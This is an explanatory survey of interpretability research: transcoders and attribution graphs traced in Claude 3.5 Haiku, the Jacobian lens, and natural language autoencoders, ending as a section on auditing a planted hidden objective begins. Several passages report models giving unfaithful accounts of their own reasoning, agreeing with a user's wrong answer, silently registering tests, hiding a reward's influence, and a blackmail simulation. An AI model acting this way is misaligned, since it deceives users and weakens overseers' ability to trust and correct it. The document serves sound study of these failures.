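A feed-forward block consists of neurons, which each pass a weighted sum of their inputs through a simple function that mostly blocks low values. Neurons are hard to use for tracing an answer because many respond to a mixture of unrelated things. If a neuron is active for both Dallas and carrots, its activity explains little about why the model wrote "Austin". Some researchers disagree and argue that single neurons are readable.

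According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature across many neurons. In an invented example, a network stores three features in two activations by giving each feature its own direction:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Dallas | (1, 0) |
| Carrots | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Opera | (−0.5, −0.87) |

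A feature's value is the sum of the activations after each is multiplied by the matching number in the feature's direction, with negative totals counted as zero. If the text mentions only Dallas, the activations are (1, 0), so Dallas has a value of 1 and the other two features have values of 0. If the text mentions both Dallas and carrots, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and interference between the two features lowers each value to 0.5. The scheme works as long as most features are absent from most text. But the first activation changes with all three features, so no single label fits it.

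### Recovering the features

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without knowing them in advance. It turns the network's activations h into a longer list of feature activations a, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

a = ReLU(W_enc · h + b)

ĥ = W_dec · a

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

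‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

where λ sets the price of using features. The example shows why the price is necessary. The three directions add up to zero, so the feature activations (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both rebuild (1, 0) perfectly. With λ at 0.1, the first costs 0.1 and the second 0.4, so training favours the explanation that only Dallas is present.

The sparsity penalty also distorts the result slightly. An activation of 0.95 for Dallas gives a lower total loss than 1, because the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises. Features found this way also have no names, so somebody has to look at the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it makes more likely, and decide what it stands for.

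### Replacing neurons with features

An autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the network, but not how the next block uses them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used transcoders, which predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. The transcoder's features can then replace the block's neurons.

Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the vector at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's block and every later one:

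a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the vector entering the block at layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's prediction of the block's output y(ℓ). JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The training loss is

Σ ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where dᵢ collects all the vectors that feature i writes, and c is a constant. The function tanh levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly active, making it stronger costs almost nothing.

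A cross-layer transcoder makes the graphs shorter because its features can write to many layers. Networks often repeat a piece of information layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer records every repetition. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a small test model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer. However, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers. If the model does the same, the shorter graph leaves out part of how it works.

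The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. The best transcoder for the 18-layer test model has 10 million features and an error of about 11.5 per cent. When its features replaced all the test model's neurons, the resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

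### Drawing and pruning a graph

The replacement model matches the original's output only half the time, so it is an unreliable guide to any particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the transcoder's error there. They also fix the attention proportions at the values the original model computed. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, but these corrections guarantee the match by construction, as with Steerling-8B's exact sum, so it doesn't show that the two models reach the output in the same way.

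In the graph for a prompt, the nodes are its tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The connection from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight between the two. Adding up all the connections into a feature gives its total before the threshold.

To find out which nodes matter most, a program converts the connections into each node to shares that add up to 1, ignoring plus and minus signs. These shares are invented:

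| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Texas | Dallas 0.8, error 0.2 |
| Say a capital | capital 0.9, error 0.1 |
| Say "Austin" | Texas 0.6, say a capital 0.4 |
| Output "Austin" | say "Austin" 0.5, Texas 0.2, say a capital 0.2, Dallas 0.1 |

Texas influences the output directly (0.2) and through the features that favour the word "Austin" (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), which makes 0.5. Dallas supplies 0.8 of the input to Texas and also has a direct connection, so its influence is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. For a whole graph with its shares in a matrix A, the program adds up paths of every length:

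B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The two error terms have a combined influence of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.14, so 14 per cent of the influence on "Austin" in this example starts in something nobody can interpret. The share can be much higher in real graphs. When the test model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", 39 per cent of the influence on that word started in error terms.

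A full graph can have millions of connections, so the program keeps only the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes. A completeness score measures the share of input to the important nodes that does not come from errors. On one prompt about an acronym, the standard setting kept 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70, and keeping 236 nodes raised it to 0.87. Researchers then label the remaining features and group related ones by hand, because no automatic grouping they tried was good enough.

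The graph is a hypothesis, so the researchers test it on the original model. They set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation and record what happens to later features and to the output. Setting the group to zero instead often changes too little, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. The test is almost certain to confirm direct connections between features, since the method computes them from the same weights, so the informative results are the effects further along, especially on the output.

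### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", giving it a probability of 98 per cent. It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first.

In the graph's two-step path, features for Dallas activate features related to Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that favour names of capitals. The Texas and capital-naming features then raise the probability of "Austin", partly through features that favour that word. The graph also contains a shortcut that connects the Dallas features directly to "Austin".

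Lindsey and colleagues finished labelling and grouping the features before they ran the interventions. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the capital-naming features mostly unchanged. Haiku then named other state capitals, mainly Albany (34 per cent) and Sacramento (33 per cent). Suppressing the capital-naming features made it continue with words that aren't capitals.

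If the answer depends on Texas, replacing Texas with another place should change it. The researchers ran a similar prompt about Oakland and noted which features stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports the results of five such swaps, with the strength of each injection relative to the features' normal activation:

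| Place injected | New answer | Probability (%) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Sacramento | 97 | 2× |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 78 | 2× |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92 | 8× |
| China | Beijing | 66 | 8× |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93 | 8× |

The prompt still mentioned Dallas each time, so this is strong evidence that Haiku represents the state and uses it to choose the capital. Swaps to places outside the United States needed unnaturally strong injections, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because those features fit less well into a circuit for US states. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues report very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

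### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition allows a more thorough check, because researchers can test every problem in a chosen range. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. The plots show exactly which of these problems activate each feature, so researchers don't have to guess from a few examples.

For 36 + 59, the network works out the sum's rough size and last digit in parallel. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates "the sum ends in 5". If "near 92" means 88 to 97, the two results together give 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

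The features for pairs of endings work like entries in a memorised addition table. The network needs an intermediate step of this kind because one feature can't detect a sum directly. Before the threshold, a feature's total is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. It follows that

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both totals on the left are above the threshold. At least one total on the right must then be above it too, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

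Interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the features for the rough size stayed mostly intact and Haiku answered 98, apparently combining the last digit of 9 + 9 with the original size. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts.

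The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. To predict the year of publication, the network in effect adds 36 to 1959 and gets 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Adding 6 and 9 resembles a step in the network, but the graph contains no carrying, and the reply leaves out the path that estimates the size of the sum. They had also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as when Haiku was given only the sum. They explain the mismatch by saying that Haiku learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned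 to add as training adjusted its weights. The reply correctly explains why the answer is 95 but is unfaithful to how Haiku computed it.

A graph can also expose reasoning that works backwards from an answer. In another test, a user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and mentioned that they had got 4. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that the user was therefore right. The graph traced the 0.8 to the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer to 1, 2 or 3, Haiku reached that number instead. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which it can compute, Haiku kept its own answer.

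### What the graphs leave out

The graph for the cosine problem doesn't show why Haiku used the user's number at all. That depends on attention, and the method takes attention proportions as given. It can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes some graphs "essentially useless". For example, when Haiku was asked a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, it chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

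Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the graphs capture only a small part of the computation. One failure involved a malware request disguised with misspellings and random capitals. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

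A graph also shows only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature that has been suppressed. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default. Features for a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppress these default features, so they don't appear in the graph for a question about him. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

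Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions on the test model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the match became much worse over further layers. For each published intervention, they also usually tried several layers and chose the one with the largest effect, which makes the results look more clear-cut than a fixed choice would.

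### From one prompt to general behaviour

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs. The Dallas graph shows that Haiku took two steps on that prompt, but not how often it does so for other places. Some of their other tests covered more cases. In poems, they found features for a planned rhyme such as "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before Haiku had started the second. When they injected a different planned word into 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the transcoder misses some of the plans.

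Comparing graphs across prompts is difficult because features are often too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. One general behaviour can therefore look like several unrelated ones. The transcoder's weights could in principle show how features interact on every prompt, but many of the strongest weights connect features that are never active together, so these weights have no effect on what the model does.

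The work is also slow. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, while the reasoning of modern models can run to thousands. The transcoder also has to be trained first. For Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 3,800 hours on one H100 chip.

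Other researchers can now make such graphs because Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library for open-weight models. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, worked on automating the interpretation. *ADAG* describes a fully automatic system that traces a prompt, sorts the important parts into 64 groups and writes a description of each. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses language models for the labelling. Automation could reduce the hours each graph takes, but it can't recover what the error terms and fixed attention leave out.

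### Are the features really the network's own?

The graphs also depend on the transcoder's features matching meaningful parts of the network, and the penalty on active features can lead to features that don't. Suppose a network represents Texas and law as two perpendicular directions, and a text about Texas law activates both with a strength of 1. Representing the text with two features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "Texas law" feature pointing halfway between them needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. A large enough dictionary of features will therefore tend to include "Texas law", even if the network treats the two ideas separately. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph does respond mainly to law and government in Texas, although the prompt has nothing to do with law.

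Features can also change with the random seed, which sets the starting numbers for training. If two autoencoders rebuild the same activations equally well with different features, neither set of features can be the only correct description of the network. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and features that never activate. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". A court choosing between equally accurate rule lists for predicting reoffending faces a similar problem, but it can read exactly what its chosen list computes, whereas choosing a different autoencoder changes only the description of the network.

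Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions in which one part kept its random starting values. These versions were only modestly worse at preserving the language model's predictions. The gap was 3 to 8 per cent on a test that used five features at a time to predict a property of the text. Another version, whose feature directions could move only slightly from their random start, preserved the predictions about as well as a fully trained autoencoder. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

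One reply is that the Anthropic studies don't rest on such scores, because they intervene in the original model. No reconstruction test can show that Haiku will answer "Sacramento" when researchers replace its Texas features with California ones. This is a good defence of the two-step account, which the work on Llama also supports, but a weaker defence of the individual features. The researchers collected a whole group of features that were active on the Oakland prompt, and a nearly random dictionary might also yield a group that together represents "California". Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with single-layer ones and with raw neurons, but not with random directions.

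They also reply that they expect better ways of dividing up a network to replace the dictionary, and that even graphs of raw neurons can be informative. Whether such tools beat simpler ones on practical tasks is a separate dispute.

### Can anyone reduce a large network to its parts?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a broader objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from the interaction of an enormous number of parts. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a model that fills a terabyte may have no explanation short enough for a person to understand. They would rather start by studying and controlling large patterns in the activations that correspond to behaviour.

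Some of the evidence from Haiku supports them. Lindsey and colleagues write that their most consistent finding was "massive complexity" even in simple cases, and that an accurate description would apparently need an overwhelmingly large graph. Adding two small numbers involves several paths and a table of digit pairs, so a complete account of how Haiku gives medical advice would probably be too large for anyone to read.

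But a person can answer a specific question about a network without a complete account of it. The researchers could tell that Haiku used the state of Texas, and that it took the 0.8 from the user's answer, even though most of the network remained unexplained. The weather comparison also partly weakens the objection, since forecasters use the physics of pressure and heat. The disagreement is about whether networks have useful parts that are larger than neurons and smaller than whole behaviours. The addition paths suggest that networks sometimes have such parts.

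The objection is strongest when an auditor wants to confirm that a model has no tendency to deceive. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant chance that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety. If it found nothing, they would become only slightly more confident that a model was safe.

This hadn't been settled by November 2026. Barez and colleagues distinguish research that aims at complete understanding from research that judges tools by their results on practical safety tasks. They warn that a partial or mistaken explanation could create false confidence. They propose evaluating claims about mechanisms on five dimensions, and cite recent calls for such claims to be reproducible and open to disproof. The Dallas account does well on both criteria, because researchers found similar steps in another company's model and the swaps could have failed.

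## Translating Claude's activations into words

Someone who traces an answer through a network still has to study and name each feature. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 put activations into words automatically. The Jacobian lens, from July, turns an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. A natural language autoencoder, from May, turns it into a few short paragraphs of English. Both indicate what the network represents at one layer and one position in the text but, unlike a graph, they don't show the steps of a computation.

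### Reading a middle layer

The logit lens, an older method, takes W_U, the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into word scores, and applies it to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This works well near the end of the network. In earlier layers, a concept may lie along a different direction than in the last layer, in which case the logit lens lists the wrong words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens also favours certain tokens and fails entirely on some models. A later method, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that the result matches the model's final output. But when an answer takes two steps, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer and miss the first step.

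The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduce in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures what an activation does to later outputs. If a program slightly changes one number in a middle layer, the final vectors change too, at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

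J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

over 1,000 prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, they compute

lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h) )

where norm rescales the vector as the model itself does before scoring, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged.

To see why the average matters, suppose a program slightly strengthens one direction in the activations and records how much the scores of three words rise.

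| Prompt | "spider" | "eight" | "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about legs | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A passage about webs | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A passage about phobias | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

On the first prompt alone, the direction seems to mean "eight", because answering that prompt involves working out a number from the spider. When the results are averaged across all three prompts, "spider" ranks first. Averaging separates what a direction generally makes the model likely to say from how the model uses it in a single prompt.

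### From spider to ant

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, and then "seven". In the last few layers it listed the next piece of "crookedly". Claude's output contained only the copied sentence.

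A list like this doesn't show that the model uses "seven", so the researchers test for use by swapping one concept for another. Claude continues "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Every word in the vocabulary has its own direction in each layer. A program measures how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contains and exchanges the two amounts. If the activation were (3, 0.5, 2), with the first number for spider, the second for ant and the third for everything else, it would become (0.5, 3, 2). Real directions overlap, so the program has to solve for both amounts together. After this swap, Claude's top answer is 6.

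The researchers tried such swaps on 50 two-step questions. The answer that fitted the new concept ranked first in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might already contain some of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. But swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

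The researchers also tested whether the same swap works for different questions. Replacing France with China changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The failures are hard to interpret because the model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

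### What Claude can do without the readable part

The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of an activation that a small number of word directions, usually no more than 25, can express. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of consciousness, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, yet it has a large effect on reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers found each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split its representation into the J-space part and the rest. Swapping only the J-space part for that of another concept produced the intended answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping only the rest produced it in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also kept the new concept out of the J-space in later layers.

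The researchers then suppressed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers, except the directions for words Claude was about to write.

| Almost unaffected in Sonnet 4.5 | Fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step factual questions |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia without answer options |
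| Judging whether a text is positive | Translating and summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Writing sonnets and decoding a simple cipher |

Suppression hurt Claude's performance on school mathematics much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. The researchers suggest that the written steps hold what Claude would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

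The tasks in the left-hand column show that Claude can use information the lens doesn't reach. In another test, Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width and broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Claude answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but didn't change where Claude broke its lines. If a topic doesn't appear in the lens, the model may still be using information about it.

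### One token at a time

Each direction corresponds to a single token, so the basic lens can't list a concept like "conflict of interest" as one item. It could list "conflict" and "interest", but a reader might think those words refer to a dispute about a loan. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes building candidate phrases and comparing each one with the activation. The lens also produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, either because the activations there contain nothing it could put into words or because the method fails.

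Anthropic commissioned a public review from an outside researcher, whose team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight Chinese model. The team used only 25 prompts for the average, so building a lens took much less compute. It also found four Chinese tokens, meaning roughly "what does this mean?", that appeared on ambiguous sentences such as a line of verse without context. A Chinese token can hold a whole phrase, so the team might have missed this with an English vocabulary. The reviewer found the evidence for stored intermediate concepts convincing, but expected the lens to miss some concepts and list others wrongly. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the argument from timing doesn't apply to every case. The reviewer thought the lens was better at suggesting explanations than at confirming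 them.

Later work gives similar reasons for caution. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied the lens to the open model Minerva-7B and found it more useful for reading activations than for changing them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) showed mathematically that the lens mostly reflects words the model might produce soon, and proposed a correction that recovers intermediate concepts more reliably.

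The results also depend on which words researchers look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict when a specially built model would print a marker in its response. Anthropic's readout reached a median AUC of 0.531 across four sets of prompts, where guessing would give 0.5. A longer word list raised the median to 0.717.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

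A natural language autoencoder can write sentences, which avoids the limit to single tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two further copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. It never sees the prompt that produced the activation. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the following error as small as possible:

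error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. The quality of the reconstruction is

variance explained = 1 − error / error from always guessing the average activation

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the autoencoder explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model reading them would be "thinking about". They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the fraction of variance explained was between 0.3 and 0.4. They then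 used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor kept learning from the new descriptions. After this stage, the autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of a line of verse revealed the planned rhyme "rabbit", as the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and also replaced related words such as "carrots". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation at the line break. If the change was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines came out garbled.

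### Why a false description can rebuild an activation

The training error measures how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description, not whether the description is true. Suppose a language model that screens loan applications relies on the applicant's postcode, and the verbalizer describes every refusal as "too much debt" and every approval as "steady income". The reconstructor can learn which kind of activation goes with each phrase and rebuild both kinds well, although neither phrase mentions the postcode. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general point that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

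A false sentence may also remain in a description because the reconstructor has learned to ignore it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness one claim at a time, since a description can score well overall and still contain false claims. Because the verbalizer is a capable language model, it may also guess things that fit the text but aren't in the activation. The summaries used to prepare it were themselves guesses about what a model would be thinking.

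The two copies could even develop a private code that carries the information in odd phrasing rather than in the ordinary meaning of the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

The descriptions contained many false claims about the prompt, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. For a text about Korean history, a description might name a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more reliable. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to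 identify individual errors. Readers can't check claims about Claude's reasoning against the prompt, as they can with claims about the prompt itself, and the error rate for claims about reasoning is unknown.

### What Anthropic found with the descriptions

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language long before Claude began writing in it, and in the Russian case they did so before any obvious clue appeared in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

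The researchers also searched the descriptions for signs that Claude represents a task as a test without saying so in its output. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), such signs appeared in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, and on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was under 1 per cent for conversations with real users.

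These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They took 50 random positions from each response and counted the response if at least one description mentioned a test. In a simulation where Claude could blackmail an engineer, this method found fewer signs than appeared in Claude's written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures only for comparisons. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the figure fell or stayed the same for every evaluation, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

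The method requires a lot of computation. For the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Each description can take about 500 tokens, so describing every position becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Tests against known answers

Claude's weights aren't public, so outside researchers have tested autoencoders for open-weight models. In June 2026, Hu and Greenblatt asked whether the autoencoders' descriptions reveal how a model solves a mathematics problem without writing any steps (*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*). Their answer was "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

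Gemma 3 27B solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. Just before these right answers, 84 per cent of the descriptions mentioned the answer, but only 42 per cent singled it out from other candidates, and 16 per cent contained anything like a line of reasoning. Only one description before the 78 wrong answers contained any such reasoning. When Hu and Greenblatt changed a single number in a problem, the reconstructions for all three models they tested were further from the true activations than a fixed average would have been, so the autoencoders are a poor guide to the details of a calculation.

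They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten fakes could produce as good a reconstruction as the real description. This supports Šekrst and Geld's argument, because text invented from the question can identify an activation just as well as text based on the activation itself.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether descriptions of activations help to predict a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". For many such cases, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Adding an autoencoder's descriptions did not improve Opus's predictions, and neither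 did using sparse autoencoders.

The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Where the edit mattered, they stated the cause for only 0.6 per cent of the claims. jaisood's blog post *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* draws the same distinction between reporting an influence and reporting whether it changed the outcome. A description can therefore be true without explaining why the model behaved as it did.

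Other results are more favourable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so the descriptions brought out information it couldn't readily report. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered a secret word from most of the models that other researchers had trained to conceal one.

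But Bazzani and Mossing found that more training can make descriptions less useful. On two of their tests, identifying a book's period and naming a plausible method for a mathematics problem, scores rose early in training and then fell while the reconstructions kept improving. A short final stage of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate. This study and the one by Karvonen and colleagues both came partly from Anthropic, so neither is an independent test, though several of their results show weaknesses in the company's method.

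### Translated activations and written reasoning

Translations and chains of thought both seem to report what a model is doing. A chain of thought can affect the model's answer, but a translation comes from a separate procedure, so deleting it changes nothing in the model. To test a translation, researchers have to turn its words back into a change in the activations, as they did with the spider and the rabbit.

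The lens leaves less room for fabrication than an autoencoder because it applies a fixed matrix instead of using a second model to write the text. It also conveys less, since a reader who sees "spider" and "legs" on a list can't tell from the list how the two are related. An autoencoder's text can describe a relation between them, but it may describe one that isn't in the activations.

In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 is told that even numbers earn a reward, and a user then asks it for a random odd number. It almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward, but the reward does appear in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one position and applied the difference to Claude's activation there. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and the change had a larger effect than one in a random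 direction, which is good evidence that the reward affected the answer. However, small changes to the prompt also altered Claude's behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through the public version of the model.

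## Auditing a model with a planted objective

Nobody knows the true reason for most of what a language model does, so a false explanation can go uncorrected. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a particular flaw, then asking people who don't know about the flaw to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025).

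### Why did the model add chocolate?

The flaw involved a reward model. To train a chatbot, a company can ask people to rate responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The company then trains the chatbot to produce responses that get high predicted ratings. If the reward model has a bias that people don't share, the chatbot can learn to exploit it.

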